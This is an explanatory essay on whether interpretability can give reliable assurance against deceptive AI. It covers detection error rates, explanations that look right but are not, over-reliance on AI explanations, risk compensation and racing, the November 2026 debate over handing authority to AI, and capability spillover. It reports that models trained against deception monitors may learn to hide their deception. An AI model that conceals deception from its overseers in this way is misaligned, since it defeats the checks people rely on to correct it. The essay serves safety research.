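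Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), written partly in response to Amodei's essay, he rejects both views. He accepts that a model's internals seem harder to fake than its behaviour. But he thinks people who favour interpretability for this reason hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either.

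Even if models never try to hide their thoughts, interpretability tools make errors, and overlapping features are hard to separate. Proving that something is absent is also very difficult. Nanda asks how researchers would know that they had not missed a deceptive circuit, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

One commenter answered that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe. Nanda added that a reconstruction that seems complete could still carry over things researchers don't understand, such as information in the exact values of the activations.

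Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. For comparison, if a model has a 20% chance of being deceptive, a tool would have to catch about 99.6% of deceptive models for one clean result to lower that chance to 0.1%. When a commenter mentioned a probe that was reportedly 95 to 99% accurate at detecting strategic deception, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

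He is also pessimistic about behavioural methods, at least for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI researchers worked on interpretability before superintelligence existed, because they might make breakthroughs he cannot foresee.

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence, partly because the chance of being caught makes deception riskier for a model. Much of its value may come from use on systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent, which should be easier to check. For those systems, he would probably try monitoring their written reasoning before interpretability. He also suggests questioning many copies of a model separately and looking for inconsistencies in their answers.

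How much another layer helps depends on whether it misses the same models. Suppose a behavioural test also catches 40% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, clean results from both lower the 20% chance of deception to about 8%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second result adds nothing and the chance stays at 13%. Interpretability can therefore be useful even with a mediocre catch rate, if its mistakes differ from those of behavioural tests.

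A more optimistic commenter thought that developers might not need to prove a model free of deception. They might only need to know whether deception was common and rising or rare and falling from one generation of models to the next. This is a much easier question, but a falling count could mean either that models are becoming more honest or that they are getting better at hiding deception.

A clean result for deception also does not rule out other dangers. As another commenter pointed out, an AI might harm people without malice or intent to deceive, for example by taking away their freedom because it had concluded this was good for them. A result may also stop being valid if a model keeps learning after release. Nanda was not very worried about this, because he thought that only a lot of further training would break the tools and that developers could then rebuild them.

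### Explanations that look right

A tool can also give false assurance by producing a convincing explanation that has little to do with the model. Researchers found this problem in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of map by replacing an image model's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down. This destroyed what the model had learned, so a map that explained that learning should have changed completely.

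Some maps changed, but those from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. People could easily find such a map convincing, since they would expect a bird classifier to focus on the bird's outline.

Some of the details have not held up. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results depend on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passes on some tasks designed to make the comparison fairer. Still, nobody should debug a model using an explanation that would be the same for any model.

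*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar check to sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where the feature would activate. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was largest for the smallest models.

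A random network has learned nothing, so these features cannot represent ideas acquired in training. They may instead reflect patterns in the text, which a random network partly preserves. Many of the features activated on a single word or part of a word. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract concepts would. The usual score did not show this difference. A good score, like an accurate probe, does not establish that the model uses the concept in its reasoning.

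Korznikov and colleagues got similar results by randomizing the autoencoder instead of the model. They set part of the autoencoder to random values, kept it at or close to those values, and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of precise edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

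In an experiment with artificial data, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would take as a sign of success. Yet most of them missed over 90% of the known features, and even the best found only 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. A model that rarely has a good opportunity to deceive anyone might rarely activate the features involved in deception, and autoencoders are most likely to miss rarely active features.

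### Whether explanations make people rely on AI too much

People also have to decide how much to trust what a tool shows them. In most experiments on this question, participants make a decision with advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and some of them also see an explanation. Researchers measure how often participants accept wrong advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them spot errors. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference easily explained by chance.

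Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on each car's photographs and one on its specifications. The advice was no more accurate when the two assessments agreed, but participants treated agreement as confirmation. When they could see that the assessments agreed, they accepted 80.0% of correct advice, up from 70.8%, and rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions.

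Both assessments came from the same AI model, so they could easily share a mistake. A probe and an autoencoder that both found nothing could mislead developers in the same way, because both tools read the same model's activations.

Participants who saw both the explanations and the separate assessments made correct decisions 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw neither. They did better because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. They would have reached 75% by following it every time. Accepting more good advice may be worth a few more mistakes when the decisions are about used cars, but in a safety review, wrongly accepting one clean result could matter far more than correctly accepting many.

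Other studies have found similar problems:

- *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, including wrong ones. Sources that people could click on reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did visible inconsistencies in the explanations.
- In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations did most to mislead people with no experience of AI, who switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time. The figure for people with experience was 36.9%, but bar charts misled that group 59.0% of the time.
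- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Advice from an AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

There is also good evidence that explanations can help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In a study with 340 people, the highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in the largest ones.

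Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but people can easily follow a highlighted line and see whether it crosses a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check and did not reduce over-reliance, but higher pay for correct answers did.

This explanation fits the used-car results, because reading about the AI's reasoning did not make it much easier to work out what a car was worth. Many interpretability results, such as sentences about what a model believes, resemble the used-car case more than the maze case.

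Some results are easier to check because researchers can change a feature and see what happens. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, let eight machine-learning researchers and engineers do this while investigating errors in image models. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on how plausible the explanation looked. But all eight corrected the errors, sometimes without identifying the cause. A successful fix can therefore also give false assurance if people take it as proof that they understood the problem. The study was small and had no control group.

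None of these experiments involved a team deciding whether to release a powerful model. Such a team would know more than most of the participants and have more time, but it might be under pressure to approve the model. The results give the team a reason to ask, before it sees a clean result, what evidence would reveal an error in its tool.

### Training on the same signal

If a developer finds signs of deception and trains the model until they disappear, the model may still be deceptive. Models trained against monitors have sometimes learned to evade them.

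In the earlier example, the tool catches 90% of deceptive models and flags 188 of the 1,000 models. If the developer discards those 188, 20 of the remaining 812 are deceptive, or 2.5%. Suppose the developer instead trains the flagged models until they pass, and of the 180 that were deceptive, 135 become honest and 45 learn to hide their deception. Together with the 20 that the tool missed, 65 of the 1,000 models are now deceptive, or 6.5%, down from 200 before training. But every model now passes, so the tool can no longer separate the honest from the deceptive, and a developer who still thinks that a pass means a 2.5% risk underestimates the risk by more than half.

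*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes lie detectors as a possible tool for training as well as monitoring, but only if they can withstand this pressure. FAR.AI believes research has not reached that point.

Goodfire, which wants to use interpretability to guide training, is more optimistic. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simple ways of training against a probe fail, but reports that modest changes have worked in the company's experiments. To reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Because training does not change the copy, the main model cannot earn a better score just by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of training,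 and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the newly trained model.

This is encouraging, but a model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. Hallucinations are also an easier target than strategic deception, because researchers can check a factual claim but have no similar way to confirm that a model has stopped scheming.

Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and for testing. Tools used in training must need little compute, because they run constantly. A final test happens once before release, so developers could use slower and more thorough methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. In the example, suppose a separate test catches 40% of the 65 deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. A clean result on that test would lower the risk from 6.5% to about 4%. If the test had the same blind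 spots as the training tool, the risk would stay at about 6.5%.

Goodfire calls such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a leading model. It also acknowledges that different tools may fail together if they rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts. Researchers could test for this by training models with planted deception against the less resource-intensive tool, then checking whether the more intensive one still detects the deception.

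## Whether reliable assurance leads people to hand more power to AI

An interpretability tool could work as promised and still leave people worse off. Unjustified trust in AI is dangerous, but justified trust also changes how people use it. A hospital with good evidence that a model rarely makes mistakes will probably let it treat more patients, and a ministry may let it approve payments that an official used to sign. Each decision may be sensible, but together they could expose people to more failures or leave them with less control over decisions that affect them.

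### Risk compensation

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. It usually removes only part of the safety benefit. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay describes the evidence for a large effect as especially strong among NASCAR racing drivers. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a study of youth ice hockey that linked helmet rules to more aggressive play.

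Suppose a company gives an AI agent 100 tasks a month and 2% of them fail, so it can expect 2 failures a month. Interpretability then helps the developer find and fix the causes of most failures, and the rate drops to 0.5%. The company can now expect 0.5 failures a month if it still delegates 100 tasks, but 2.5 if it responds by delegating 500. At 400 tasks, it can expect 2 failures a month, the same as before.

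The company may still be better off. Its successful tasks rise from 98 to 497.5, a gain of 399.5, while its failures rise by 0.5. The change is worthwhile unless one failure does as much harm as about 800 successes do good, which is unlikely for travel bookings but quite possible for a power grid.

People may also use their new confidence to delegate more dangerous work, so the number of delegated tasks can greatly understate the increase in expected harm. If the company keeps its 100 old tasks and adds only 20 new ones, but a failure in a new task does 50 times as much harm, the expected harm rises from 2 units to 5.5.

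Whether failures happen independently doesn't affect the expected number, but it greatly changes the worst case. Copies of one model could all fail together, as in the example of the AI soldiers. In the extreme case, where the copies only ever fail together, the company used to face a 2% chance of 100 simultaneous failures and now faces a 0.5% chance of 500. If it could recover from 100 failures but not from 500, the more reliable model has created a new risk of ruin. If 100 failures would already have ruined it, the risk of ruin has fallen by three-quarters.

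### Models of safety research and racing

*Notes on risk compensation* includes a simple model of one AI company. Other people do an amount of safety work S, and the company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The company values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without advanced AI. It therefore maximizes:

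expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. When k is 1, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Company's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.1 |

In this model, each increase in safety work makes the company better off but lowers the chance of survival, because the company uses the extra safety to deploy more capable systems. When k is 0, the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work people do. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if the company thinks a world without AI would be worse than the catastrophe.

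These results depend on the formula for survival, on the company wanting ever more capability, and on the company holding back because of the danger. One commenter doubted that AI companies were showing "meaningful restraint". If a company already builds the most capable system it can, safety work can't lead it to build a more capable one, so the work simply helps. The essay's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but thought this could change as systems became more dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Amodei has since argued, in September 2026, for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of several rival companies supported him.

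Competition gives companies another reason to take more risk when safety improves. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance less risky, but it also lets each company accept more risk for higher performance to beat its rivals, which can cancel the entire benefit.

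A safety improvement keeps its benefit if companies are already so close to the limits of performance that going further would be too expensive. Small improvements are therefore more dependable when companies are reckless than when they are fairly cautious. Total risk ends up higher than before the breakthrough only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

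*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a preliminary model of two rival states in which a net loss occurs more readily. Each state can wait, deploy a weaker but safer version of a technology, or deploy a more powerful version that could cause a disaster for both. Making the powerful version somewhat safer may tempt a state to deploy it instead of the weaker one. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point at a lower level of safety than friendly ones, because they need less reassurance to deploy the powerful version.

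Fudenberg and Koh's own model makes it easier to see which kinds of safety research might backfire. Two companies develop AI at speeds between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger until the leading company passes the threshold. Beyond it, a disaster can end both companies' profits. In the simplest version, the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant, λ. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If the companies start level at the threshold:

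- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot keep to the safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to the safe pace, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 1.2, the companies can keep to the safe pace and face no risk. If a new tool cuts the rate to 0.4, they race, and the chance of disaster is about 33% in the first unit of time. But if the tool also speeds up safety research, raising g to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6 and the safe pace becomes possible again.

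Interpretability could have either effect, though Fudenberg and Koh do not model it. A monitor that stops some disasters lowers λ, while a better understanding of how models acquire their goals could raise g. If nothing else changes, the monitor is the more likely of the two to encourage racing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They get there in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on how much computing power each devotes to capability research. Safety audits do not slow the race in this model, because each company still gains as much from speed. But requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while the common limit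 lowers it to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures illustrate how the policies compare and are not forecasts of the danger.

Real companies may respond less strongly than any of these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the effect of competition. In its simplified race, players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Neither the models nor the experiment measures how much more work people would give an AI system after an interpretability tool had cleared it.

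### Opacity as a barrier to adoption

Better assurance can lead people to hand more power to AI only if a lack of assurance is holding them back now. Amodei wrote in 2025 that organizations did not use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody could fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He thought interpretability could help people set those limits. He also considered opacity a legal barrier in some cases, such as mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations.

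The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made a similar point about defence. It said that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, national security and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, with the explicit aim of using AI more fully in those settings.

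But people already delegate a great deal to models they do not understand. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Programmers can run and test code and undo many of the mistakes, and opacity is a much weaker barrier to delegation when errors are visible and easy to reverse.

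Other kinds of assurance could therefore remove much of the barrier without interpretability. Supporters of self-driving cars, for example, cite accident statistics, which can show that a car crashes less often than human drivers do even if nobody understands its neural network. Lenders could use simpler models whose reasoning is easy to explain, or persuade legislators to relax the law. People also delegate more readily when mistakes are easy to undo. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that developers may try less hard to prevent an AI agent's errors if they can reliably reverse them, particularly when someone else pays for the repairs. It suggests recording every reversal against the reputation of the agent that caused it, much as airlines record near-misses.

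A track record is less useful for rare or unprecedented decisions. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an organization needs about 3,000 uses without a failure, all similar to the cases it cares about. It can get that many from car journeys or insurance claims, but nuclear crises are too rare. A deceptive model could also have an excellent record. Interpretability would increase delegation most for rare or unprecedented decisions, where mistakes could be hardest to reverse.

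The earlier example is based on the company staying at 100 tasks without interpretability. If better testing or pressure from competitors would have pushed it to 500 tasks anyway, it would have had 10 failures a month at the old rate, and interpretability would have cut them to 2.5. Because 2% of 125 is 2.5, interpretability leads to fewer failures if the company would otherwise have delegated more than 125 tasks, a modest increase from 100.

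### Losing influence without an accident

Failure rates do not measure how much control people give up when they delegate decisions to AI. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a month, and AI's share rises from 100 to 500. Even if the AI never makes a mistake, people now make 500 decisions instead of 900. A lower failure rate does not return those 400 decisions to people, and it may be why the agency delegated them.

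Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) develop this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reasons to keep them reasonably content, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can drift away from what people want, and people have less power to correct them, even if no AI deceives anyone or seizes power. Changes in one area can reinforce changes in another. For example, companies that need few workers could use their wealth to weaken labour laws.

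People could lose influence to AI even if every system were honest and did exactly what its users asked, so inspecting individual models might find nothing wrong. The loss comes from how many roles AI fills and from the incentives of the institutions that use it. It is mostly a loss of control, although it would also affect survival if institutions eventually stopped providing what people need to live. Even company directors could lose influence if they had to follow their systems' advice to remain competitive, so the loss does not require power to end up with a small group of people.

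*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. In roon's view, organizations that embrace AI do better than others and, whatever their original goals, end up giving more of themselves over to it. Reliable assurance would add to this competitive pressure by making it harder for a cautious organization to justify moving slowly.

Interpretability could also help people keep some influence. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. If officials could see why a model recommended a policy, they could challenge its reasoning and perhaps learn from it. Officials stay involved when they read an explanation and argue with it, but a certificate that the model is safe gives them a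 reason to stop reading. Organizations under pressure will probably prefer the certificate because it saves far more time.

Verified honesty would also make a model more persuasive. Today, a person deciding whether to give an AI system internet access might dismiss its promises because it could be lying. If a trusted tool confirmed that the system meant what it said, the person would have much less reason to refuse, though the system could still be wrong about what would happen next.

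### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about how far this transfer of decisions should go. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Those who hold this view think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They cite self-driving cars as a precedent.

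The report also cited Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

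Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if that meant some loss of efficiency or security. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

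Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of people in AI safety support a handover. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Amodei's reply matches what Amodei had said publicly before.

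People may expect a handover without wanting it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus" and says it rests on a shared sense that the outcome is inevitable. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He still thought AI rule would be much better than everyone dying.

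Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear for a single car or drug, but less clear as tasks accumulate. An AI system that drafts a city's budget, forecasts the effects of alternatives and answers the council's questions has completed several tasks, and the council can still vote against the budget. But if the councillors always approve it because they have no independent way to judge it, the AI is doing much of the governing.

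The argument from self-driving cars relies on a track record, so interpretability was not central to this dispute. But when people oppose giving a decision to AI, a reliable interpretability tool could remove their current objection that nobody knows whether the system is trustworthy. They would then have to argue that people should make the decision even if they would make it less well. Amodei and his critics both accept this principle for government, but they would need to defend it every time a better-performing system was available.

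Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. He thinks every alternative to handing control to AI is at least as bad, except not building such systems.

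### Using assurance to refuse

Better evidence can also lead people to delegate less. If a tool caught a model "red-handed", as Amodei hopes, a regulator or a worried employee would have evidence instead of only a suspicion.

The effect of a reliable interpretability tool on delegation depends partly on what people would do without it. Two organizations might each review 100 models and use a model only if they think the chance of a dangerous flaw is below 5%. The tool catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. A defence ministry knows that 10% of its models are flawed, so without the tool it uses none of them. With the tool it uses about 90, one of which is probably flawed. A software company knows that 3% of its models are flawed, so without the tool it uses all 100, including three flawed ones. With the tool it uses about 96, including an average of 0.3 flawed ones.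 The tool therefore greatly increases delegation at the ministry, but slightly reduces it at the company while removing most of the danger there.

Evidence of danger could also make rivals more cautious. The commenter who questioned whether companies were showing restraint thought that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are. Without that agreement, the least worried developer may press ahead while everyone else waits. Research that reveals the remaining danger can be valuable even where risk compensation is strong, because it does not make anyone feel safer.

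Reliable tools could also help people supervise AI without giving it final authority. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI monitoring and control to keep people in charge and to keep well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz, who discusses the proposal, writes that it would require a cap on the rate of AI progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

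An organization can decide how to use a safety gain before it has one. The company in the earlier example could stay at 100 tasks and cut its failures to one every two months, or take on up to 400 tasks without failing more often than before. It could also reserve certain decisions for people, however reliable the model became. Such limits would be much easier to keep if competitors had to observe them too, since a company that holds back alone may lose business.

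## How much interpretability speeds up AI capabilities

An organization can limit how much work it gives a model, but it cannot stop rivals from using published interpretability research to build stronger ones. This is a form of capability spillover, in which work meant to make AI safer also makes it more powerful. Soares worried that the biggest discoveries of this kind would come too early. In the cases published so far, interpretability has helped improve models, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

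### From understanding to capability

Researchers who know how a model does something can design a new architecture that does it better or with less computing power. They can also trace a fault to bad training data, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. Removing such data makes a model more useful as well as more predictable, so developers have a commercial reason to do it. Debugging may also reveal that a model has an ability it usually fails to use. Researchers can sometimes fix this by editing the weights, without retraining the model.

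Developers would make many of these improvements anyway by trial and error, so the spillover is only what interpretability adds.

### The Hungry Hungry Hippos architecture

The best-known early case is H3, a language-model design that *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) proposed as an alternative to the Transformer. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length. In 2022 these models were still worse than Transformers at predicting text.

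To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tests connected with interpretability research. Researchers at Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, and argued that they account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In one test, a model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and should answer 2, because 2 followed the first "a". In the other, it must recall the token that came after a special marker. Models using attention answered correctly every time on both tests. On the marker test, one existing state space model scored 35.6% and another, called GSS, scored 6.8%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing.

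H3 combines two state space components by multiplication. One keeps a short record of recent tokens, and the other can store a token for the rest of the text. In the example, H3 can detect that the previous token was "a", store the 2, and output it when "a" appears again. It scored 100% on the marker test and 99.8% on the other test.

The researchers then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. The Transformer's perplexity was 20.6, and the state space models had these results:

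| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between GSS and the Transformer. Much of this large improvement is probably due to the diagnosis that came from the tests. But H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 point, and GSS with two attention layers beat the Transformer by nearly as much, 0.8 points.

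Interpretability was only one of H3's sources. The model's design also drew on an older method called linear attention, and much of its speed came from FlashConv, a program that uses the hardware more efficiently. The test with letters and numbers is older than the field of interpretability. *Zoology* (2023) traces such tests back to psychological models of memory and to neural network research from 1969, and cites researchers who tested networks on similar tasks in 2014 and 2016. Someone could have found the weakness in state space models without knowing about induction heads, though perhaps later.

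H3 influenced later designs. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes it as the first model to close most of the gap with attention, and FlashConv as a direct ancestor of later software for running such models. The next major advance was selectivity, which lets a model process tokens differently depending on their content.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which introduced a successor to H3, used similar tests on models with only one or two layers. Scores on the recall test tracked how well larger models predicted real text, which suggests that developers could use small models to screen new designs before training them at full size. The researchers credited work on induction heads as an inspiration, but they didn't fully understand their own design and left it to future work to explain how a single layer of it performed recall.

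### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small Qwen model

The most widely publicized recent case comes from MIT. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics. Astra edited 0.016% of its weights, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The announcement describes Astra as reading and writing weights "natively", which makes the method sound like an alternative to interpretability. In fact Astra used a standard interpretability technique:

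1. It ran the model and confirmed that it often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The researchers' instructions had already mentioned looping as a possible problem, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, point out.
2. It wrote four pairs of short texts, one version with productive reasoning and the other with looping. It averaged the model's activations on each kind and took the difference as a "loop direction", much as researchers do when they build a probe.
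3. It changed weights in two layers so that they would push the activations away from this direction.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, gives the formula for the edit:

w_new = w − α (u · w) u

Here w is one column of weights, u is the loop direction scaled to length one, and α is the strength of the edit. If a column's component along the loop direction, u · w, is 0.5, setting α to 1 reduces it to zero, and setting α to 6 changes it to −2.5. Astra set α to 6 and edited 64 columns in each layer. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covered 131,072 weights in total.

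A control experiment suggests that the direction of the edit mattered. The model scored about 9% on practice problems without edits, 12.5% after an edit along a random direction, and 55% after Astra's final edit. Astra had therefore found an internal cause of the model's behaviour and confirmed it by editing the model, which counts as interpretability even though no human did the analysis.

Wang and colleagues show that the edit is equivalent to a form of steering. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have done the same. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the right weights with a standard optimization method that took minutes. In his tests, the resulting edit scored 51.7% using Astra's direction and layers, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit, and changed one-eighth as many weights.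 It still scored 47.8% when the direction came from a simple program that detected repetition.

The gain in ability was much smaller than the headline suggests. Qwen's developers ship this model with its long written reasoning, or "thinking", turned off, and warn that it tends to loop when thinking is on. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent replication by Jonathan Coletti, who tested both settings:

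| MATH-500 score | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited model | 50.2% | 43.6% |

Turning thinking off produced most of the improvement that the edit did. The edited model's best score was 4.4 points above the unedited model's best, and even this gain is uncertain. In another independent test, the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% with thinking off, depending on how the tester counted answers. People who used the edited model with thinking off got slightly worse results than before.

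Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that fixing loops only lets the model finish answers it could already work out. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

The fact that an AI system did the work may matter more than the score. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, thinks models from a year or two earlier would have failed all of the tasks in the MIT experiments. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that in one of these tasks Astra used a method published by human researchers to correctly identify components that copy text. If AI agents can apply published research themselves, a technique that few engineers have time to learn could spread quickly through a company's work, including its work on the agents' successors. Franzen (2026), in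 *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that Maxime Fournes, who leads the campaign group Pause AI, warned that successful weight editing could accelerate dangerous progress.

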